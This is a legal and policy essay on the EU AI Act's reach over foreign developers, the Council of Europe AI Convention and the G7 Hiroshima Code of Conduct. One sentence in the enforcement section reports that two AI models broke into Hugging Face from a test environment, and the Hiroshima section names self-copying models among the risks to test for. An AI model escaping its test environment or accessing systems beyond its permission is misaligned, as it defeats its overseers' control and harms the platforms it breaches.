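# The Council of Europe AI Convention as an alternative to national AI laws that reach foreign developers

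## Why laws that reach foreign AI developers are disputed, and the case for a treaty

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg. It works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, largely by drafting treaties, and its best-known institution is the European Court of Human Rights. It is separate from the European Union, though its members include all 27 EU states as well as non-EU states such as the United Kingdom, Turkey and Switzerland. An EU regulation applies directly in every EU member state, whereas a Council of Europe treaty binds only the states that ratify it. States outside Europe can also join many of these treaties.

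In May 2024 the Council adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), the first binding international treaty on AI. The Convention applies those same three concerns to AI, and it opened for signature that September. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 through its Hiroshima Process.

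People often propose these two instruments as the answer to complaints about unilateral reach, where one state, or the EU, applies its own AI law to developers based abroad without their home state's agreement. The main target of these complaints is the EU's AI Act of 2024. The bluntest version comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, whose *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism" over countries that have no voice in writing them. But much of the harm ITIF lists comes from governments, such as Kenya's and India's, adopting EU-style data laws themselves. That raises different legal questions from a regulator in Brussels pursuing a company in Nairobi.

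### Making rules and enforcing them

International lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction in two. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make rules for conduct. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel people to follow them, for instance by searching an office or seizing money, and it is much narrower. Kastlová (2024), in *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR*, explained the limit to the EU's data protection regulators: no state may perform an official act on another's territory without that other state's consent. (The GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, also reaches companies abroad, so most of the practical experience comes from there.)

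To regulate conduct abroad, a state needs a close enough connection to the people, property or acts concerned. Under the effects doctrine, a state has that connection when foreign conduct has substantial effects on its territory. Kastlová doubts that the GDPR meets this standard, because it applies when a foreign company targets people in the EU, however slight the effect. She calls its legitimacy "at least controversial". Azzi (2018) disagrees in *The Challenges Faced by the Extraterritorial Scope of the General Data Protection Regulation*, calling the EU's claim to jurisdiction broad but "rather legitimate" and in line with what other jurisdictions do. They seem to disagree mainly about how large an effect must be before it counts, and international law sets no numerical threshold.

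Courts limit the doctrine through comity, the practice of restricting the reach of one's own law out of respect for another state's law and interests. In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), vitamin manufacturers had fixed prices worldwide, and distributors from countries including Ecuador and Australia sued in an American court over vitamins they had bought outside the United States. The US Supreme Court accepted that US antitrust law can apply to foreign conduct that harms American buyers. But these plaintiffs' losses were independent of any harm in America, and other governments had their own ways of dealing with cartels, so the Court read the statute narrowly to avoid unreasonable interference with those governments' authority.

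*Right to be forgotten in the digital age* describes conflicting judgments by the EU's top court on whether an order to remove online content can apply worldwide or whether comity, or respect for other countries' legal authority, confines it to the EU. But judges use comity mainly to interpret unclear laws, so it helps a company much less when the legislature has explicitly said that the law applies abroad.

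### What the EU and South Korea claim

The AI Act does say so. The first paragraph of *Article 2* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists whom it binds, and for companies outside the EU the points work as follows:

- Point (a) covers providers that place an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, or put a system into service there, wherever the provider has its seat. A provider is whoever develops the system or model, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name. Free products count. General-purpose models are those that can serve many uses, such as the large models behind chatbots.
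- Point (c) covers providers and deployers in other countries when the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". A deployer is an organisation or person using a system professionally. Neither needs to have sold anything in the EU.
- Points (d) to (f) cover the firms in between: importers, distributors, manufacturers that sell AI with their products under their own brand, and the authorised representatives of foreign providers.

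The remaining points, (b) and (g), deal with deployers and affected people inside the EU.

Point (c) reaches furthest. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, give the example of a credit score that a firm generates in Lagos or Nairobi and a European lender relies on. The Act may apply to that firm even though its system never leaves Africa. The position is different for a fraud-detection tool that an African bank uses only internally. They say the meaning of "used" is unsettled. The Act's preamble refers to output *intended* for use in the Union, but the article itself omits "intended", and neither text requires a substantial effect.

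Several exemptions limit the Act's reach. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or systems and models built solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory in California can therefore train any model without falling under the Act, provided that it does not place the model on the EU market or put it into service there. Free and open-source systems are also exempt, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. Foreign public authorities have a narrower exemption, which covers law enforcement and judicial cooperation with the EU under adequate safeguards.

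Foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models must generally appoint a representative in the EU, which William Fry's *A practical guide to the extraterritorial reach of the AI Act* treats as one of the conditions of serving EU customers. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, whichever is higher for large companies. Providers of general-purpose models face the 3% ceiling. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission has also had the power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate their models and restrict access to them.

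The timetable has moved. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. With those changes, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) incorporates in an update of October 2026, the dates are:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans on certain AI practices |
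| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties, and fines for model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark synthetic content, for generators already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as hiring and credit |
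| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, reaches as far abroad as the EU's law, but with weak penalties and a delay in imposing them. Article 4 extends the Act to acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea. This wording is close to the standard effects doctrine, though it omits the word "substantial". Foreign companies above certain size thresholds must name a domestic representative. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

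Even the EU has less power to enforce its AI rules outside its borders. Under the Omnibus, inspectors from the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, can ask national authorities and the police to help with an on-site inspection and can seek a warrant from a national judge. All of those authorities belong to member states, so a developer in San Francisco does not have to let the inspectors in. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Gao Ya's article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, then complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

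### Brussels, Strasbourg and the argument for a treaty

EU rules also spread to other countries without anyone enforcing them there, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) follows the usual distinction between a de facto effect, in which companies apply EU standards to all their products because running two versions costs more, and a de jure effect, in which other governments use EU law as a template. Crum doubts that the AI Act will repeat the GDPR's success in either form, because regulators everywhere are still unsure what AI rules should contain. He expects them to borrow from one another instead.

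The rival idea is the "Strasbourg effect", a phrase from the Oslo law professor Lee Bygrave. Chris Marsden and George Christou took it up in *European AI regulation may lead the world* (Open Forum, 2023). They pointed out that many countries had joined the Council of Europe's data protection convention rather than simply copying the GDPR. The convention has 55 parties, including states in Latin America and Africa. Marsden and Christou predicted that more nations would copy the AI treaty than the AI Act, though neither text was final at the time.

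It is unclear how separate the two effects are. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* lists four Brussels effects, one of which is the adoption of EU standards in international agreements such as the Council of Europe's AI treaty. ITIF criticizes the same connection, arguing that the EU encouraged countries to join the older data convention as a stepping stone to GDPR-style law. People who object to the content of EU rules may therefore not find the Council of Europe treaty much better.

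The objection to unilateral reach is about consent, though, and there a treaty has more to offer. The argument runs on four premises.

1. The developer's home state consents. A Chatham House essay, written soon after the Convention's adoption, presents it as open to all countries that share its values, wherever they are. The negotiators left each country free to apply the principles through its own legal system, on the reasoning that a more flexible treaty would attract more members.
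2. Duties do not conflict. Wade Hoxtell, in GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance* (2025), warns that national approaches alone risk fragmented rules and uneven protection. He wants the EU to work out global standards together with other countries, so that the Brussels effect is no longer "a unilateral export" of European rules.
3. Enforcement abroad gains a legal basis. Kastlová notes that a foreign state can give the consent that regulators need either case by case or in an international agreement.
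4. Retaliation is less likely. Hoxtell comes near to this when he describes the treaty as a possible alternative to "power-driven technological competition".

The evidence is strongest on enforcement. Kastlová examines a case in which the Dutch data protection authority fined Locatefamily.com €525,000 for failing to appoint an EU representative, the same kind of duty that the AI Act now imposes. She treats the company as US-based and concludes that the fine very probably could not be collected in the United States. American courts do not enforce foreign penalties, and no statute or treaty makes an exception for data protection. The US Federal Trade Commission has cooperation agreements with the Dutch and Irish authorities, but these are voluntary and cover only conduct that both countries prohibit.

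In *Towards the Effective Extraterritorial Enforcement of the AI Act* (2024), the legal scholar Michał Czerniawski argues that EU lawmakers did not address enforcement abroad, although the GDPR had already shown how difficult it is. In a later Verfassungsblog essay, *EU’s Digital Sovereignty and the Rights-Based Imperative* (2025), he predicts that companies caught between two legal systems will obey the one with stronger and more credible enforcement.

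This supports a treaty less than it may appear to. Kastlová studied only companies with no establishment, representative or assets in the EU, because regulators can pursue assets in Europe under local law. The largest American AI developers have subsidiaries and revenue in Europe, so the Commission's ability to fine a local entity or restrict a model probably matters more for them than anything a California court would do. The enforcement gap remains for small firms with no presence in the EU. A treaty would close it only by obliging its parties to assist one another's regulators or honour one another's fines, which a statement of shared principles does not do.

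Harmonizing laws through a treaty also makes it harder to win governments' consent. In copyright, for example, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU law, and recital 106 of its preamble says that this applies wherever the training took place. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, a post by the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais, calls this attempt at extraterritorial effect particularly controversial. A developer could train a model lawfully at home and still fail to meet the EU requirement. To remove that conflict, a treaty would have to define lawful training, and governments that disagree about the definition would be less willing to sign. The flexibility that Chatham House's contributor praises attracts states by leaving such differences in place. Even on the Convention's central question, how to deal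 with private companies, each Party chooses its own approach.

Laws that reach foreign developers risk retaliation. PYMNTS reported that the legal scholar Edoardo Celeste spoke of the "weaponisation" of EU digital rules, which have become bargaining chips in wider negotiations with the Trump administration. A treaty would not necessarily prevent this, because a government that dislikes the content of a rule can just as easily threaten tariffs over the domestic law that implements a treaty.

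### Territory, refusal and delay

Defenders of unilateral reach also make a more basic argument, that much of it is not extraterritorial. The legal scholar Joanne Scott introduced the term "territorial extension" for laws that apply only when there is some connection with the regulator's territory, but then take account of conduct elsewhere. For example, a country that inspects imported meat may ask how the foreign slaughterhouse operates, and no producer is obliged to sell there. Point (a) of Article 2 fits this description well because the provider chooses to enter the EU market. Point (c) fits less well because the Lagos firm's customer may have brought the output into Europe. Recital 106 is harder still to defend this way because all the copying may have taken place abroad, although the duty starts only when the model enters the EU market.

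The label also depends on which connection to a territory one considers. *Aligning digital sovereignty with physical territory* (2026) traces how EU digital law moved from testing where computer equipment is located, to where a company is established, to where people receive the service. All three tests are territorial, but the last covers almost every large online company in the world.

States can also refuse to consent to a treaty. Hoxtell, who favours the treaty, thought it highly unlikely that the United States would ratify it under President Trump, and the US government opposes foreign AI rules more generally. If the United States, home to most leading developers, stays out, the treaty route gives no legal hold over them. Requiring the EU to wait for American agreement would in effect give the United States a veto over EU rules on what companies may sell in Europe.

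Meanwhile, people keep using foreign developers' AI products. Czerniawski argues that the EU has a constitutional duty to protect fundamental rights online, including against companies based elsewhere, and that basing its claims on internationally recognised human rights would also weaken the accusation of overreach. *GDPR as global data protection regulation* goes further on data law, arguing that the EU should influence how others treat its residents' data abroad wherever it can. These arguments support acting before a treaty exists, but they offer little guidance on whether a government should try to negotiate one at the same time.

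That question arose in a trade dispute about shrimp. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries that did not require their trawlers to protect sea turtles as American trawlers did. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1998 its Appellate Body accepted the conservation aim and did not object in principle to making market access depend on an exporting country's policies. The United States lost because of how it had applied the ban. It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had made no serious attempt to negotiate with the four complainants. It also insisted on essentially its own programme regardless of conditions in other countries, and it gave countries seeking approval no proper hearing.

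The United States then revised its guidelines to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and opened talks with states around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia argued that the United States had to conclude an agreement. The Appellate Body disagreed in 2001. It held that the United States had to make serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate but did not have to succeed, because otherwise any country in the talks could block it by refusing to agree.

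The rulings concern trade in goods and an exception for conserving natural resources, not AI, and they create no general duty to seek a treaty before legislating. Still, they offer a reasonable test. Under that test, a state should try in earnest to negotiate with the countries its law affects, and should accept foreign rules that achieve a comparable result. The second requirement gets less attention in the AI debate, and the AI Act does little to meet it. The Act allows testing bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU to assess high-risk systems, but it has no general procedure for recognising another country's AI law as equivalent.

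## How the Convention was negotiated and what it requires, 2019 to 2024

In May 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, where its member governments make decisions, called for a study of whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. That September it assigned the study to a group of experts, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI). Only member states could vote, but the United States, Canada and Japan took part as observers, as did the EU, companies and campaign groups.

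In its feasibility study of December 2020, CAHAI argued for a framework convention. Such a treaty sets broad principles and leaves states much freedom in carrying them out, whereas an ordinary convention imposes more concrete duties and gives rights to people or companies. According to the legal scholar Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, CAHAI favoured the looser form because detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to accept general ones, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation.

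The study also listed gaps in existing law, including the lack of common international norms, which CAHAI saw as an obstacle to trade in AI systems and to trust between countries. This concern resembles the complaint about conflicting duties in the argument for a treaty. But the final text does little to address it, and the only relevant provisions Stoyanova points to are the articles on the parties' conference and on co-operation.

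A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence replaced CAHAI in January 2022 and received a mandate to negotiate that June. According to the treaty's Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024), eleven non-member states joined the talks: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel, the Holy See, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay. The home governments of American and Japanese developers therefore helped write the treaty, which they had no right to do with the AI Act. China, India and Russia did not take part in the talks.

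The European Commission, which negotiated for all 27 EU members, deliberately slowed the talks in 2022. The AI Act was still going through the EU's legislature, and the Commission had no negotiating mandate until November, so serious bargaining began only in spring 2023. Negotiators finished in March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

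### The bargain over private companies

The Council of Europe keeps governments' negotiating positions confidential, and in April 2025 the secretariat refused Stoyanova's request for the preparatory papers. Much of what outsiders know therefore comes from press leaks and from seven interviews that Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, conducted that summer. He spoke to two members of the negotiating committee's bureau, a government participant, a Commission representative, an AI expert, and one person each from civil society and the private sector. His account of national motives depends on what these few people remembered.

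By that account, the Commission and the United States dominated the talks, although the United States had no vote. The most contentious issue was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The Americans would accept binding rules only for the use of AI by public bodies and by companies working on their behalf. Congress was still debating its approach to AI, and President Biden's executive order on the subject applied largely to federal agencies, so the American negotiators had little domestic authority to accept anything wider. They wanted an opt-in, under which the treaty would cover other companies only if a state chose to include them. The United Kingdom, Canada and Japan backed them.

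The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default but let states opt out of covering them. This fitted the AI Act better, and Commission officials thought the treaty should make clear that companies as well as governments had responsibilities.

The Americans and their allies mostly won. A state can ratify the treaty without applying its principles to private companies in general. But the Commission obtained a requirement that each state declare how it will deal with those companies, and Hoxtell credits the Commission's resistance with preventing their complete exclusion.

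The two sides reversed roles on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on their security uses of AI. EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty, and the United States eventually conceded.

Many EU governments also preferred a loose treaty with many members to a strict one with few. A weak treaty was easier for them to accept because the AI Act, which reaches foreign developers, would apply in the EU market whatever the treaty required. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the companies that attended the negotiations, but private-sector attendance fell considerably after the draft of July 2023. American firms expected no new rules from the treaty, and European firms expected to face the AI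 Act anyway.

The drafts show how much the negotiators removed. Stoyanova compared the versions that the committee made public:

| Subject | First draft, June 2022 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | The treaty applied to public and private actors alike | States choose how to address most private activities |
| Individual rights | Rights to see relevant records, to obtain human review and to know when one is dealing with AI | Duties on states to provide information, a way to complain and, where appropriate, notice that one is dealing with AI; no express right to human review |
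| Levels of risk | Separate rules for significant and unacceptable risks, including bans | No levels; each Party assesses whether it needs a ban |
| Oversight | National supervisory authorities, whose procedures could lead to bans | One or more independent "mechanisms" of each Party's choosing |

The committee had dropped the risk levels by January 2023, and most of the other changes appeared in the July 2023 draft. The confidentiality rules prevent anyone outside the talks from documenting the exact reasons for these changes.

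### What Article 3 requires

In the treaty text published by the Council of Europe (2024), Article 3 covers activities at any stage of an AI system's life that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It then puts different duties on states depending on who carries out the activity:

- **Article 3(1)(a):** Each Party "shall apply this Convention" to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors acting on their behalf. This includes contractors and public procurement, so it would cover a benefits office that hires a foreign company to screen claims with AI.
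- **Article 3(1)(b):** Each Party "shall address risks and impacts" arising from all other private actors' AI activities, in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying Chapters II to VI to them or by "taking other appropriate measures". It can amend the declaration at any time.

Most of the Convention's substance is in Chapters II to VI, which require states to protect human rights and democratic processes and to apply principles such as transparency, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy. They also deal with remedies and with assessing and reducing risks.

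Hoxtell calls the outcome an opt-in and in places describes the treaty as excluding the private sector. "Opt-in" is accurate for Chapters II to VI, which no Party has to apply to ordinary companies. But the Explanatory Report makes clear that point (b) binds every Party and that addressing risks means more than acknowledging them, so a Party that took no measures would be in breach.

It would not have to do much, however. The drafters accepted that a Party might rely on administrative or voluntary measures instead of passing new legislation, and elsewhere they include guidance and industry agreements on self-regulation among the ways to carry out the treaty. A government could therefore plausibly argue that it complied by pointing to its existing discrimination law and a voluntary code for developers. Stoyanova finds it hard to draw a clear line between the two options in point (b), since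 a state that applies the treaty's principles also has wide discretion about how to do so.

Article 3 also exempts matters of national defence from the treaty, in wording that the drafters took from the Council of Europe's statute. A Party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whether a public body or a company carries them out, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law. The treaty still covers ordinary policing as long as national security is not at stake, and it covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses.

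The treaty does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a system is available, its design and development should in principle also comply with the treaty. As under the AI Act, a laboratory can do most of its work on a new model before the main duties apply, though Article 25 of the Convention calls for Parties to exchange information about risks that arise in research.

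### Jurisdiction and the comparison with cybercrime

The Convention has no rule on which state may regulate a company that operates in several countries. It does not limit laws that apply abroad, or require a Party to recognise another Party's AI law or product approvals as equivalent to its own. The word "jurisdiction" appears once in the English text, in a clause on the division of powers within federal states. Article 32, on "territorial application", lets a state specify the territories to which the treaty will apply, which matters mainly for territories with a different legal status or legal system.

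Article 3(1)(b) may even give a government a reason to regulate foreign developers. It requires each Party to address risks from private actors without mentioning where those actors are based. If a Californian company's system creates risks for people in Europe, the EU could say that applying the AI Act to that company is one way to meet its treaty duty. This is an inference from the wording, and the Explanatory Report does not discuss the case. But the EU's decision to sign the Convention, which Stoyanova cites, provides for implementing it exclusively through the AI Act and other relevant EU law.

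The Council of Europe has dealt with jurisdiction in a treaty before. Its 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lists offences, such as illegal access to computers, that each party must make criminal. Article 22 requires each party to establish jurisdiction over these offences when they are committed on its territory, on its ships and aircraft or, under certain conditions, by its nationals abroad. Parties can enter reservations on every ground except territory. If several parties claim jurisdiction over the same offence, they must consult, where appropriate, about which of them is best placed to prosecute.

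Even the Budapest Convention lets states claim criminal jurisdiction under domestic law on grounds that Article 22 does not list. Still, it gives governments a common list of grounds and a duty to consult when their claims overlap, although consultation does not guarantee agreement. It also has detailed rules on extradition and mutual legal assistance. The AI Convention has none of these provisions. This is probably partly because it defines no offences or specific company duties, so negotiators had no shared rules whose enforcement they could divide among states.

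Of the advantages claimed for a treaty, the Convention best provides state consent. A state that ratifies it agrees to its principles, which it may have helped write, but does not agree to let another state's regulator supervise its companies. Duties can still conflict, because two Parties can implement the same principle through incompatible national rules.

The treaty also adds little to enforcement abroad. Parties must co-operate and, "as appropriate", exchange useful information. The Explanatory Report goes further and describes this as a duty to give one another "the greatest measure of assistance", but neither document obliges a Party to serve legal papers, help with an inspection or collect a fine for a foreign regulator. The treaty would not help the Dutch authority that fined Locatefamily.com collect the fine in the United States, even if both countries were Parties.

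States that took no part in the negotiations cannot freely join the Convention, although Hoxtell describes it as universally open. Under Article 31, they can accede only after it enters into force, and only if invited with the unanimous consent of the existing Parties. These conditions apply to Kenya and Nigeria, where the AI Act may already reach some firms.

### Stricter laws, EU rules and disputes

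Under Article 22, nothing in the AI Convention may limit a Party's ability to grant "a wider measure of protection" under its domestic law or under existing or future binding international instruments. A government whose companies are subject to the AI Act therefore cannot argue that the Convention sets a maximum level of protection.

Article 22 concerns how much protection a state may give and does not permit states to regulate abroad. General international law, including the disputed effects doctrine, still governs where and to whom a state may apply its rules.

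Under Article 27(2), a disconnection clause, EU members apply EU rules among themselves on matters that the Convention covers, as long as doing so is consistent with the Convention's object and purpose. The same applies to other Parties to the extent that EU rules bind them, for example because they participate in the EU's internal market. The clause does not cover relations with the remaining Parties, so if the EU and Japan both ratified, the Convention would apply between them in full. Ratifying would not mean that Japan accepted the AI Act, and it would not protect Japanese companies from the Act.

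If Canada, as a Party, believed that the EU was applying the AI Act unreasonably to a Canadian developer, it could raise the matter at the Conference of the Parties, which Article 23 creates to follow up on the treaty. The Conference can help settle disputes and recommend how to interpret the text. Its recommendations are not binding, but Parties should take them into account in good faith.

Canada could also rely on Article 29, which requires Parties to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. No court or arbitrator can take the case unless both sides agree. Because the Convention has no rule on when a Party's law may reach foreign developers, Canada would struggle to identify an article that the EU had breached. In the shrimp dispute, by contrast, the complaining countries had a tribunal that could rule on how the United States had applied its ban.

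Parties account for their compliance mainly through reports. Under Article 24, each must report to the Conference within two years of becoming a Party, and periodically after that, on what it has done under both points of Article 3(1). The Conference decides the format of these reports. It must also adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, so the first states to ratify will settle much of how the system works. Hoxtell expects EU members to form the largest bloc among them, which would give the Commission considerable influence.

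Governments could add rules on jurisdiction or recognition later. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and the drafters expected major changes to come through protocols. But an ordinary amendment takes effect only once every Party has accepted it, and the negotiators had already struggled to agree on much more modest provisions.

### Criticisms and replies

Civil society groups objected most strongly to the treatment of companies. As Hoxtell reports, they argued that most of the risks come from AI that private firms design and use, and AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, warned that leaving companies out would send "a dangerous signal". The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, shared some of this concern. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, it regretted that the text does not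 cover public and private actors "to an equal extent". (CAIDP is the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research group.)

Defenders can argue that under point (b) no Party may ignore companies, and that the United States would not have signed a stricter text. The drafters also expected that governments that do not apply the treaty's principles to companies would develop their approaches over time. But the treaty sets no deadline for that, and a Party can amend its declaration to do less as well as more.

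In *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), the legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu criticise the EU for steering the treaty toward the AI Act's approach. Hoxtell's interviews support part of this criticism by showing that the Commission timed the talks around its own legislation and pressed for compatible, risk-based rules.

The EU had limited success in exporting its AI Act through the Convention. The treaty has none of the Act's risk categories, and the American position on companies prevailed. The drafters took their definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and they list both the G7's Hiroshima Code and the AI Act among the documents they took into account. The EU seems to have been more successful at keeping the treaty from interfering with the Act.

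Stoyanova agrees that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, but she disputes that abstract duties must be weak. She compares the Convention with the AI Act, under which a system that helps officials examine asylum claims can escape the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". The Convention has no such threshold, and its general duties apply to any system within its scope that could interfere with human rights. She also expects courts to use its principles when they interpret human rights law. In some circumstances, respect for human autonomy might come to include a right to refuse a decision made by AI.

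This is a good reply on behalf of people affected by AI systems, at least in Europe. Much of it depends on the European Court of Human Rights, which has no authority over the United States, Canada or Japan. The Court had not yet decided a case on harm from AI when Stoyanova wrote, and she also doubts that existing human rights law is specific enough to fill in the treaty's general terms. Abstract duties are little help to a developer trying to satisfy several governments at once, however demanding a court might eventually make them, because the practical requirements still come from each country's own law.

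The gap is widest for the general-purpose models that the largest developers sell around the world. The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of these models, whereas the Convention refers only to "artificial intelligence systems" and contains no duty aimed at general-purpose AI. A Party could impose such duties when it addresses private-sector risks, but it would have to write them into its own law and decide whether they applied to developers abroad.

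## The G7 Hiroshima Process, 2023 to 2026

The G7 aimed its Hiroshima Process mainly at the companies that build general-purpose models, for which the Convention has no specific duties. It launched the process at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023 in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. On 30 October that year, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed a set of Guiding Principles and a more detailed Code of Conduct (the Hiroshima Code) for organisations developing advanced AI.

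In December the G7's digital ministers put both into a Comprehensive Policy Framework, whose principles cover everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, see the framework as a promising sign of international alignment. The G7 agreed on it in less than seven months, whereas the Convention took almost two years from negotiating mandate to adoption. But the G7 had much less to settle, because its documents would not be binding.

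Other governments can support the process through a Friends Group, which Japan's prime minister announced in May 2024. It began with about 49 countries and regions, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*, and had 66 in March 2026, when it published an action plan (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). That is more than the Council of Europe's 46 members, but joining requires little of a government. The action plan consists of voluntary projects such as workshops, podcasts and training courses.

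### What the Code asks developers to do

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has eleven actions:

- **Actions 1 and 2:** find and reduce risks during development, and watch for weaknesses and misuse after release.
- **Actions 3 and 4:** publish what each system can and cannot do, and share information about incidents.
- **Actions 5 and 6:** adopt risk management policies, and protect models and data against theft.
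- **Action 7:** help people identify AI-generated content, for instance through watermarks.
- **Actions 8 and 9:** give priority to safety research and to uses of AI in fields such as climate and health.
- **Actions 10 and 11:** support international technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Under Action 1, developers should test systems at several points, particularly before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. The G7 lists dangers to look for, such as help with making biological or nuclear weapons, skill at exploiting software flaws, and models that copy themselves. Developers should document the tests and fix the problems they find. But the Code sets no level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. Its closest provision is a general statement that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose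 substantial risks to safety, security or human rights, and each company decides what "substantial" means.

Under Action 4, which is looser still, developers should "work towards" sharing information about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, including with public authorities "as appropriate". The G7 did not define an incident, name an authority or set a deadline. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A blog post like the one about the Hugging Face break-in might well have been enough under the Hiroshima Code.

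The wording on copyright is also mild. The G7 encourages "appropriate safeguards" for protected content, which a developer that trained its model lawfully in Japan or the United States can probably accept without changing anything. The AI Act's requirement to have a policy on EU copyright law, wherever training took place, is much harder to accept.

The G7 offered the Code as "voluntary guidance" for developers to follow while governments worked on more lasting rules, not as a replacement for laws like the AI Act. It let each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way and said that organisations should comply with applicable law.

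### Consent from companies instead of states

The Code raises few sovereignty objections because the G7 addresses developers directly and each developer decides whether to take part. No government imposes a binding rule on another country's companies, so there is no need to argue about the effects doctrine or collecting fines abroad. A home government also has little reason to retaliate over a promise its own companies chose to make.

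In effect, the company consents instead of its home state. This makes little difference for American, Japanese and Canadian developers, whose governments helped write the Code, but it matters more for a company such as AI21 in Israel, which could report on its practices even though Israel is not in the G7.

Company consent is a weaker basis than state consent, however. A state that ratifies a treaty takes on a legal duty and may have to pass laws that bind unwilling companies, whereas a company that volunteers commits only itself and can stop whenever it likes. The Code carries no penalty, and a developer that ignores it breaches no obligation. Companies with poor safety practices probably have the least reason to join, so a voluntary scheme is likely to miss the developers that other governments most want to reach.

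Governments regulate foreign developers mainly to protect their own residents, and a developer cannot consent on those residents' behalf. The Code removes the complaint of the developer's home state by leaving those residents to rely on the developer's goodwill.

### What companies reported in 2025

At the G7's request, the OECD created a reporting framework to monitor voluntary use of the Code. It tested a questionnaire in summer 2024 and opened the framework in February 2025. The first version had 39 questions under seven themes, from risk evaluation to labelling AI-generated content. Organisations attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD publishes the answers and invites annual updates.

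OECD staff do not check whether the answers are true. *The Difference Between Reporting AI Governance and Doing It* (2026), by the software company Airia, cites the framework's FAQ, which states that the secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD also warns that listing an organisation does not certify that it complies with the Code.

The OECD published 19 reports under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in spring 2025 and had published 25 by the end of the year. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviews the 24 available by late November. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. None came from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, although all three belong to the G7. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that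 had advised on the reporting framework's design filed a report.

Participation among well-known developers was uneven. The second column below draws on the list that Bogen and colleagues compiled, and the third on the pledges that the OECD (2026) published when it launched a revised version of the framework:

| Developer | Report by late November 2025 | Pledge in May 2026 to use version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
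| Microsoft | Yes, 60 pages | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes, 30 pages | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes, 23 pages | Yes |
| Google | Yes, 28 pages | No |
| Anthropic | Yes, 10 pages | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

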